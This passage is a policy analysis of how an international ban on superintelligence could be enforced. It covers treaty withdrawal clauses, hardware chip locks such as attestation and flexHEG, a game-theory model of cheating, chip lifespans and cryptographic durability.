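The treaties most like an AI ban tend to have short notice periods for withdrawal. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which comes closest to a complete ban on a class of weapons verified by inspections, has unlimited duration but lets a party leave on 90 days' notice in the case of extraordinary events.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
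| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan's notice in 1934 ended it for everyone |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, later unlimited | Three months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
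| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unlimited | 90 days | Nobody has left |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Expired in 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Twelve months | Nobody has left |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Unlimited | Twelve months | Not in force |

Members can violate a treaty without withdrawing from it. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme while belonging to it, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention has no inspectorate, so the Soviet government could cheat while remaining a member.

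Two of the less familiar withdrawal clauses would be useful in an AI ban. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined, a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends. A similar rule would help an AI ban because governments would be most tempted to race for a decisive technology during a war. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that withdraws keeps its duties under other international law, above all the 1925 protocol against using poison gas. A norm against building superintelligence could also bind a state that had left the AI treaty if the norm became customary law, but that requires wide and consistent practice, which would take time to develop.

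### Deciding whether a ban continues

The NPT began with a fixed term. Article X required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods". Immediate termination was not an option. In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a formal vote, because a majority was clearly in favour.

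The countries without nuclear weapons used the 1995 decision on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to bargain. Along with the extension, the conference adopted a stronger review process, a set of disarmament goals that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The United Nations adopted a test ban treaty in 1996, but it has not entered into force. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Once the extension was permanent, the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to withhold it.

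A fixed first term could likewise help an AI ban by encouraging cautious governments to try it, but renewal would depend on the politics of a single year. The 1995 conference on extending the NPT met soon after the Cold War, when the largest powers all wanted the treaty to last. An AI ban might come up for renewal when one of them thought it was ahead in AI.

The ban on mining in Antarctica works differently, because deadlock preserves the prohibition. Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol, signed in 1991, prohibits all mineral resource activity except scientific research and has no expiry date. Until January 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, the parties can amend it only if all the consultative parties agree. These are the states with voting rights in Antarctic affairs, of which there are now 29.

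From 2048, Article 25 of the Madrid Protocol allows any consultative party to the Antarctic Treaty to call a review conference. The conference can adopt a change by a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. The change takes effect only after three-quarters of the current consultative parties ratify it, including all 26 original ones. Even then, the mining ban continues unless "a binding legal regime on Antarctic mineral resource activities" is in force, with an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. Any proposal to lift the ban must include such a regime.

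The United States insisted on a withdrawal clause. If the conference adopts a change that has not taken effect within three years, any party may announce its withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. The earliest a party could leave this way is therefore around 2053. The protocol has no other withdrawal clause, so the presumption against withdrawal in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would probably apply in the meantime.

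The Antarctic model would transfer fairly well to the prohibition in an AI ban. Governments could lift the prohibition only once they had agreed on a system for deciding which projects were safe. Finke calls this kind of requirement, which loosens a ban when met, a relaxation condition. The model would not suit the compute threshold, because deadlock weakens the threshold. The Antarctic rule also hasn't faced a serious test, since mining there would be extremely expensive and governments gave up little by prohibiting it. They had spent most of the 1980s negotiating a treaty to regulate Antarctic mining, but Australia and France rejected it in 1989.

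### How often states leave treaties

States withdraw from multilateral treaties regularly but infrequently. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. At least one state had left 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent. The share was 14 percent for treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, perhaps because many had become outdated.

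In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt uses a narrower definition of exit, counting only cases in which one state left while the others remained bound. Schmidt found 572 exits from 2,579 treaties between 1945 and 2010, fewer than one for every hundred of the 74,255 ratifications.

Neither count is very reassuring about an AI ban. Helfer left out two-party treaties and treaties without an exit clause, so the data cannot show whether omitting the clause keeps states in. The totals also count a country abandoning an obsolete convention the same as a superpower leaving an arms control treaty. Between 2002 and 2020 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. An AI ban would join the small group of treaties between military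 rivals, which has a poor record.

Departures also come in clusters. Only 222 of the 572 exits Schmidt counted were the first from their treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the 1997 convention against landmines, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. A threat from a non-member would be a stronger reason to leave an AI ban, because a single country outside the ban could endanger all the others.

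A state that leaves a treaty loses some goodwill among the remaining members. Schmidt compared how often other countries ratified agreements with a state before and after it left a treaty. Members of the abandoned treaty ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years, while countries outside the treaty did not react this way. The effect was larger for prominent withdrawals, and after exits from security or economic treaties it extended to agreements on other subjects. These are averages over the 222 first exits only. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage would probably accept a much greater loss of cooperation.

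### Strict exit rules and the willingness to join

The usual argument for making withdrawal easy is that it persuades states to join. Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to insurance, because governments that can leave if a treaty turns out badly will sign more readily and accept deeper commitments. If withdrawal is too restricted, they may refuse to join, or join and cheat when complying becomes more burdensome. Finke similarly argues that, unless the parties can physically stop one another's AI work, an AI treaty that leaves a government too little freedom makes a violation more likely.

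When a treaty is easy to leave, its parties prepare for one another's departure. Helfer notes that states invest less in complying with a treaty if they expect their partners to leave. Under an AI ban, a government worried about others leaving might keep more chips than it needed and hold a team of researchers in reserve. Those precautions would shorten its breakout time and alarm the other parties. Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal because they fear that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others would follow.

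The length of the notice period for withdrawal depends on which danger the drafters have in mind. Finke proposes four months, about the time in which developers have built the fastest frontier data centre to date. The concern is that an outsider may have just acquired enough chips to catch up, so the parties need to be able to leave quickly enough to stay ahead. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would recommend having no withdrawal clause. According to Finke, four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010. Scher and colleagues worry more about the party that leaves, so they chose a period long enough to remove its chips.

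The MIRI draft's exit rule should give most countries little reason not to join. Countries that never join would face export controls on AI chips and the same threat of force as those that leave, so joining and later leaving would make a country about as badly off as never joining. The rule gives the United States and China a stronger reason not to join, because they already have the chips and could build more. The ban would not be worth joining without both of them. They would probably insist on keeping their hardware if they left, as the United States insisted on a way out of the Antarctic mining ban. If they got this, the treaty would give the other parties up to a year's warning but would not stop a determined government from using its chips.

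## How locks built into AI chips would enforce a ban

A chip lock reports or limits what an AI chip does, using a mechanism in or around the chip. Technical papers call these locks hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some would need only new software on existing chips, while others would need a new chip design. If every large data centre ran on locked chips, a government that wanted to abandon a ban would have to get around the locks on its own chips as well as give notice of withdrawal.

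### Simple locks

The most basic lock is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or activity. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip, and the chip signs its reports with that key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but forging it requires the secret key. Nvidia's H100 already does this so that cloud customers can confirm that a rented machine runs genuine firmware (the low-level software built into a device). An inspector in another country could use the same feature to check which firmware a chip is running.

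Attestation cannot yet verify a whole frontier training run, which takes thousands of chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, and notes that the protected mode on current AI chips does not cover work spread over several chips.

A location check uses attestation and the speed of light. Servers at known places send the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal could travel further and back in that time. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing its key. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could show that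 a chip had left the country, but it could not distinguish between neighbouring data centres or show what the chip was computing.

An expiring licence lets a chip run for a limited time or a limited number of operations. If the issuing authority does not renew it, the chip slows down or stops. Under a scheme from the research organisation RAND, an unlicensed chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal speed. Licences alone would enforce a training limit badly, because a licence that covered any kind of work could not be used to block training while allowing other uses. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP, the level of training the MIRI draft prohibits, in under three hours. It might also perform that many operations in three hours of answering customers' questions, which the draft allows.

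Cluster limits restrict how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside a fixed group. Chips training a large model together usually exchange data constantly, and an H100 can do so with its neighbours at about 900 gigabytes a second. One proposal would allow full speed inside an authorised group and less than 1 gigabyte a second outside it. With groups of sixteen, this would build the MIRI draft's cluster rule into the hardware. But distributed training weakens such limits, and start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet links. According to Ansari, nobody has worked out what speed limit would stop frontier training and still permit other large computations, such as climate simulations.

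Software can also identify what a cluster is probably doing from its power use and network traffic. One classifier recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. That test did not include operators trying to hide what they were doing, and Ansari found no systematic test that did.

### A workload under flexHEG

The most developed design for a lock that checks the work itself is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned a three-part report on it. The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes two main components. A small computer called the guarantee processor checks the AI chip's work against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical tampering.

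Suppose a company wants to train a model under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. In the strongest version of the design, the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, so the company's code and data have to pass through it. The processor counts the operations the chip performs. But a thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days with each chip performing only 10^21, so no single count would reveal a violation. The guarantee processors therefore have to exchange encrypted counts and add them up without counting any work twice. If the company paused the run and resumed it on other machines, the total would have to move with the model.

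The processors can stop the chips if the run is about to pass the limit. If it stays under the limit, they can sign a statement confirming this, which an inspector can check without seeing the company's code, data or model.

The enclosure must do more if the lock has to enforce the rule as well as report on it. For reporting, it only has to show signs of tampering, because a government that wants to cheat secretly cannot let inspectors find large numbers of opened enclosures. A government that is openly leaving the ban does not care what inspectors find, so the enclosure would have to detect the intrusion and permanently disable the chip, for example by wiping its secret keys and blowing microscopic fuses. False alarms would have to be very rare, since each one would destroy an expensive chip.

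Petrie and Aarne want the whole system to add little to the cost of a data centre. Their rough guess is that developers would accept an extra 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it and 20 percent with high-level political support.

### Changing the rules by signature

The rules in a flexHEG device are part of its firmware, so governments can change them after the chip has left the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that a small group of major states or blocs approve these changes. The manufacturer would store each approver's public key in the guarantee processor when it assembles the device.

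To lower the compute threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, for example, the approvers would agree on the change, and engineers would write it into new firmware. Each approver would then sign the firmware with its own secret key. When a data centre loaded the update, the guarantee processor would check the signatures and install the new rules only if all were present. It would also block any return to an earlier version. So a government could not loosen the rules alone, even on chips in its own country.

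Governments would worry that whoever designed the lock had hidden a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They prefer an open design that experts from rival countries develop together, justifying each choice. If the countries could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor. Every chip would carry both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another. Aarne and Petrie think this redundancy might raise the added cost from about 5 percent of the chip's price to about 10 percent.

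### When the approvers disagree

An owner who preferred the old rules could decline to install an update. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would have each version of the firmware expire after a set time, perhaps three months. The device would then lock unless the owner had installed a newer version.

Expiry would fix the MIRI draft's deadlock problem, because a disagreement over the threshold would stop the chips instead of leaving the old limit in force.

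That would also let any approving government shut down AI data centres everywhere by refusing to sign. If it had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, it could disable its rivals' chips and keep using its own. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. This works poorly with only two approvers. If an extension needs one signature, either government can preserve an outdated threshold indefinitely, and if it needs both, either can again shut everything down. With three approvers, two could together extract concessions from the third.

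An approver could also abuse its power to extend a firmware version. If every government signed stricter firmware after a frightening discovery, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old version for its own data centres, and the chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Inspectors could use attestation to check which version chips were running, but the government might say that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that would not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

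Devices could instead fall back on a baseline ruleset, which would be restrictive and never need renewal. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because it would always permit sufficiently small computations. It might also let hospitals and businesses keep running existing models while blocking research on new ones. This looks like the best option for an AI ban, since a deadlock would then stop dangerous work without causing a disaster that forced governments to give in. But Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology.

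### Rules about later rules

Firmware could also restrict what later firmware may contain. For example, a ban could require only a majority of signatures to tighten the threshold but unanimity to loosen it. The guarantee processor would have to determine automatically whether an update tightens or loosens the rules, which is easy for a single number but much harder for a long list of permitted workloads. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise rule against updates that unfairly disadvantage a particular country.

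They consider a different restriction more feasible, a ratchet that lets the rules become only more permissive. Engineers could create one by never forcing updates, because owners would then install only the versions that gave them more freedom. This would protect owners from abusive rules later, but nobody could make them fix security flaws in the original firmware.

A ban could use this ratchet by starting with a ruleset that prohibits all computations above a moderate size. Governments would then add exceptions as they became confident that certain kinds of work were safe. Aarne and Petrie imagine this happening after a major accident. The weakness is that governments could never lower the size limit. If algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, the same limit would in effect be about 240 times laxer after five years.

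Chips could instead be built to accept only stricter rules, which would let governments tighten limits as algorithms improve. But a mistaken ban would then be nearly impossible to loosen on existing chips, because they would reject looser rules even if every government signed them.

### Would rivals keep the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game-theory model to examine whether two rival powers would stay in an agreement that relies on flexHEG. Each power can comply or secretly cheat. If either detects cheating, the agreement collapses and both race to build advanced AI.

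In the model, staying in the agreement is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. There are three unknowns: W is the value of winning the race, p is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the probability that the first power to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating is therefore worth W × (1 − p) × q, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

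In their main example, Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. They base the 10 percent loosely on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The agreement is then stable as long as q is below 0.74, so a government would have to be almost three-to-one confident of winning before it expected to gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection would keep q closer to 0.5.

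Their result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. The table applies their formula to other values and gives the highest q at which the agreement still holds.

| Value of winning (W) | 10% risk of catastrophe | 33% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | Any | Any |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | Any |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The first power to cheat would presumably have at least an even chance of winning, so any figure below 0.5 means the agreement fails no matter how quickly cheating is detected. Aarne and Petrie say W could lie between 2 and 10 if governments valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, but chose a lower number because they assume states care less about gains beyond what they already have.

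The paper is also too optimistic in concluding that cheating is never worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/W, because its inequality gives 1 − 1/W. If W, the value of winning, were 10, the risk would have to exceed 90 percent, not 10 percent. As the paper acknowledges, treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable. If losing the race were worth 0.5, the limit on q in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

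In this model, p is the risk as governments perceive it. A government that agreed with MIRI that superintelligence would probably cause extinction would have little reason to cheat. But a successful ban would prevent the accidents that might keep later governments convinced, so p could fall over the decades even if the true danger did not.

The model also suggests that successful cheating would give a government a larger lead under locks than under inspections alone. Under inspections alone, each side keeps unrestricted chips and can respond quickly when the other cheats, although the resulting race would be very fast. Locks make cheating harder, but if one government broke them, its rival's chips would still be locked. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a firmware flaw that could unlock many devices at once.

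### Locks against withdrawal

Scher and colleagues left stronger barriers to withdrawal out of the MIRI draft, and each has drawbacks. One of them, mutual kill switches, would let American officials disable Chinese data centres and Chinese officials disable American ones. A government planning to leave could first defeat the switch by cutting its connection or removing the device, unless the chips destroyed themselves when someone tampered with them. Either government might also use its switch in a crisis unrelated to AI.

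Shared licences avoid the problem of blocked signals because a chip stops working if it doesn't receive a new licence. If a government left the ban, the others would only have to stop signing licences, and its chips would shut down when their current ones ran out. Ansari compares the idea to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who would hold the keys, or what would happen if one government stopped responding during a war or a change of regime.

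Placing data centres in third countries needs no new technology, because the host could seize the building or cut its power. But the United States and China would both have to move important infrastructure abroad. Either country might also pressure the host, or the host might decide to use the chips itself.

### What exists in 2026

The locks that would do most to enforce a ban are the least developed. The table gives Ansari's April 2026 ratings, which run from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative".

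| Mechanism | What exists | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Established practice in other fields | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by response time | Existing chips could run the software | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | The H100 has counters, but they do not resist tampering | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches and expiring licences | Detailed circuit designs | Requires R&D |
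| flexHEG | A design and early component work | Requires R&D |
| Cluster limits built into the chip | No such chip | Speculative |
| Licences that several governments must approve | No prototype | Speculative |

The proposed off switches would take up little of a chip. One design would scatter about 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. At 40,000 transistors a block, they would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The hard part is making the blocks withstand tampering by a government that has the chip in its own laboratory.

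Ansari argues that locks only need to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof. That standard would suit a treaty whose members want to remain in it, but it would not stop a government that had decided to leave from doing so.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested a gentler control, which slows a chip by restricting its use of its own memory. In simulations of an older Nvidia chip, the restrictions cut performance by up to 80 percent with very little extra circuitry. They designed the control to restrain a misbehaving AI system, and their simulations covered running models, not training them, so the results are little evidence of how it would affect training. Even if performance fell by the full 80 percent, a violator could make up the loss with five times as many chips.

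Petrie and Aarne hoped to have flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that if chipmakers built it into their main designs, the new chips would displace the old ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. They suggest that adding a device to existing chips, perhaps in place of the network card, would be quicker. New firmware requiring periodic authorisation would be quicker still, but it would rely on the limited physical security that chips already have. They are confident that some version of the system is feasible, although early versions might be less secure and support only simpler rules. It is a separate problem how well any of these locks would hold up over decades, as chips age, hardware is replaced and stocks of unlocked chips remain.

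### Law and politics

American law may soon require something close to the simplest lock. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, aims to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to comply with the draft: inspections of the buyer's facilities, company statements, or signals that reveal where a chip is.

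The Chip Security Act would do little by itself to enforce an AI ban. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. It covers exported chips and gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require checks on where they are. Periodic audits would satisfy this requirement, so the department could carry out the law without putting any new mechanism in a chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could prepare for audits that were not random. The bill concerns the location of chips, so it would not limit what anyone computed on them.

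The Chip Security Act has a good chance of passing because its supporters have attached it to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the final package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three chip bills, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A scandal involving Nvidia has added to the pressure on Congress to act (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*,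 2026). As of 5 December the chip bills were not yet law.

Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop American companies from selling China chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. This could make a shared system of locks harder to build. American locks would not reach China on chips it cannot buy, and the restriction gives Chinese companies more reason to make their own chips, which would need Beijing's agreement to carry locks.

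The American chip industry has opposed the tracking requirement. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The disagreement concerns tracking, which is much easier than remote control. Nvidia has been firmer about kill switches, saying in 2025 that its chips had none and that adding them would be a gift to hackers.

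China objects to American control over chips on grounds of both trade and security. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's reaction in July to the plan to put the three bills into the defence package. A year earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. After that dispute, Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a lock that only Americans had designed.

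Ansari considers sovereignty the main objection to disabling chips remotely, because many states would refuse to give a foreign authority that much leverage. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip might make the idea more acceptable and harder to abuse. According to Ansari, nobody has yet designed such an arrangement in detail.

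## Whether chip locks could last for decades

Even if governments agreed on a lock and chipmakers built it into every new AI chip, enforcers would still have to deal with the chips already sold and with anything that later weakened the new locks. The H100 is only four years old, so nobody has watched a modern AI chip age for even a decade.

### Chips made before the locks

According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and about 16 million H100s' worth were running. The total sold had tripled during the year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would put the total above 50 million H100s' worth by the end of 2026. None of these chips has a lock that could enforce a ban, and the number without locks will grow until locks are introduced. Ansari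 cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering and four more years to deploy it widely.

Sources disagree about how quickly the old chips would disappear. Shilov, in the technology magazine Tom's Hardware, extrapolated the most common figure, a loss of 9 percent a year, from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. Meta used 16,384 H100s, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. In 54 days, processor faults interrupted the training 148 times and memory faults 72 times. Those 220 faults equal 1.3 percent of the number of chips, or about 9 percent over a year. But a chip that interrupts a training run may work again after a restart or a repair.

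Older hardware has a longer record. The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee ran 18,688 Nvidia processors for about six years, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* found that their reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke looked at the survival curves for the best-cooled cage, where more than 95 percent of processors lasted three years. After six years, between just over 60 percent and just over 90 percent still worked, depending on position, a loss of roughly 2 to 8 percent a year.

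*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites much higher failure rates at IBM, 2 to 5 percent a month. Many of those failures needed vendor repairs, and repaired machines go back into service, so even the lower rate overstates permanent losses. The table starts with 20 million H100s and applies three of these rates.

| Rate of loss | Basis | Left after 10 years | Left after 25 years |
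|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | Best-placed Titan processors | 16 million | 12 million |
| 9 percent a year | Extrapolated from Llama 3 | 7.8 million (39%) | 1.9 million (9%) |
| 2 percent a month | IBM's lower rate, with no repairs | 1.8 million | 47,000 |

In the middle case, the chips left after 25 years could together perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about nine minutes. They could repeat the training of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, in about three days. Epoch AI estimates that this training run, for a time the largest known, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

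No violator would have all of these chips, so the danger depends on how many escape the records. Smuggling gives some idea of how many might. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. If 660,000 H100s went missing from a ban's records and 9 percent failed each year, about 62,000 would still work after 25 years. In about three months, they could match the computation used to train Grok 4.

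Waiting for old chips to fail would also do little against algorithmic progress. Suppose restrictions on research held that progress to 1.1-fold a year. If 9 percent of chips failed each year, the surviving chips could train about as capable a model in year 25 as the whole hidden stock could in year one, because 0.91 × 1.1 is about 1. With faster progress, the hidden stock would become more dangerous every year even as it shrank. A violator could also leave chips switched off until they were needed, and these would probably last longer than chips in daily use because heat does much of the damage.

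Owners often stop using chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that an old chip becomes uneconomical once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. Half of leading chip designs drop out of frontier training within 3.9 years of release, according to Epoch AI. Older chips can do other work for much longer; Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. A government building a forbidden system would care little about electricity costs, so retired chips remain a risk until destroyed.

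Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records and government registries. Owners would then send some of the chips back to have locks added. Most chips would be easy to find, because five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to miss some chips, since a government can make a company falsify its records. They would accept a gap comparable to the computing power available from consumer devices. That standard may be good enough for regulating frontier companies, but it is much looser than the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s.

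### Cryptography that ages

Licences, firmware updates and attestation all rely on digital signatures, which are secure only as long as nobody can calculate the secret key from the public one. That depends on a mathematical problem staying hard to solve. Anyone who solved it could issue licences, install firmware and forge the reports that inspectors read.

Changing the signature scheme is much harder on a chip than on a website. Designers often build the key and the checking circuit permanently into the silicon so that an attacker cannot alter them. In one off-switch design that Ansari reviews, each security block has the public key wired into read-only memory and about 9,000 logic gates that check only ECDSA signatures. If ECDSA became unsafe, the chip would have to be replaced. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, replacing 20 million chips would cost $680 billion. Newer chips provide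 more computing power per dollar, so the actual cost would be lower, but factories would need years to make them.

Locks that keep the signature scheme in firmware are easier to update, but the chip accepts only updates signed under the old scheme. Once someone breaks that scheme, the chip cannot tell a genuine update from a forged one. Governments would have to switch schemes before that happens, and they might get no warning, since an intelligence agency that found a weakness would have good reason to keep it secret.

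Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published replacements meant to resist such computers, including a signature scheme called ML-DSA. The same year, NIST proposed to stop approving ECDSA after 2035, and it recommends moving to the new standards. Under that proposal, a chip made in 2030 with ECDSA wired into it would use an approved scheme for only about five years.

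A scheme can also fail suddenly after years of scrutiny. Rainbow, a signature scheme proposed in 2005, reached the final round of NIST's competition for quantum-resistant standards. Beullens (2022), in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, then showed how to recover a secret key at Rainbow's lowest security level in about 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. Rainbow did not rely on lattices, so the attack does not affect ML-DSA.

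Rainbow's failure is a reason not to trust any one scheme for the length of a ban. The older methods may fail sooner than expected, and their replacements have had only a few years of public use. A lock could require two signatures from unrelated schemes, so that an attacker would have to break both. NIST has also standardised hash-based signatures, which do not depend on lattices and which cryptographers generally consider a conservative choice. These signatures are large, but that does not matter much because a chip rarely checks new firmware. Even with these precautions, a designer in 2030 could not guarantee that a lock's cryptography would still be secure in 2060.

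### Attackers with years of access

A government that owns a locked chip can study it for as long as it likes. The chip's physical defences cannot change after it leaves the factory, while laboratory equipment keeps improving, so a chip made in 2030 might have to withstand the tools of 2050. Makers of protected processors have repeatedly had to revise their designs after researchers found ways around the protections. The H100's security features are a weak starting point because they do not protect against physical attack.

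Ansari thinks that a state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on individual chips, but that unlocking thousands would be too expensive even for a very capable government. How much protection this provides depends on how many chips a violator needs. In a year, about 3,200 unlocked H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP, the illustrative dangerous amount used earlier, but only 32 could reach the draft's limit of 10^24. As algorithms improve, the dangerous amount would steadily fall, and so would the number of chips needed to reach it.

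Ansari is more worried about tampering before the chip leaves the factory, because one alteration to the design could reach a whole production run. Aarne and Petrie would station representatives of each major bloc in the factories and have a party other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor. They would also examine about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. A random sample of that size would probably catch a large fraud but miss a small one. The chance that it includes at least one compromised device is 96 percent if 3,200 devices are compromised, 63 percent if 1,000 are, and only 3 percent if 32 are.

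### If more countries can make advanced chips

Whoever controls the factories decides whether chips have locks. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their system could not stop a country with its own chip industry from leaving the locks out.

Few countries could make their own AI chips today. The chips depend on TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023. TSMC is now building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC will still own them, but more governments will have advanced factories on their soil that they could take over in a crisis.

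China already has a separate supply chain. Huawei's Ascend chips made up about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. IFP, an American think tank that supports export controls, argues that Chinese companies cannot make AI chips at scale because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

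Analysts disagree about how long China will stay behind in chipmaking. Ansari cites one who puts it generations behind in advanced lithography, another who sees its latest chips approaching recent Western designs, and a third who thinks self-sufficiency is years or even decades away. A game-theory study that Ansari also reviews found that overly strict export controls can speed up the growth of the rival's chip industry. China also has reasons beyond AI to build its own chip industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply as the United States.

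A new manufacturing process that did not need today's enormous factories could spread chip production further. Barnett considers this speculative and unlikely soon, because new processes have historically taken decades to mature. That is more reassuring about the 2030s than the 2050s. A violator also would not need a large industry, since 1 percent of the AI computing power sold in 2025 would equal more than 130,000 H100s.

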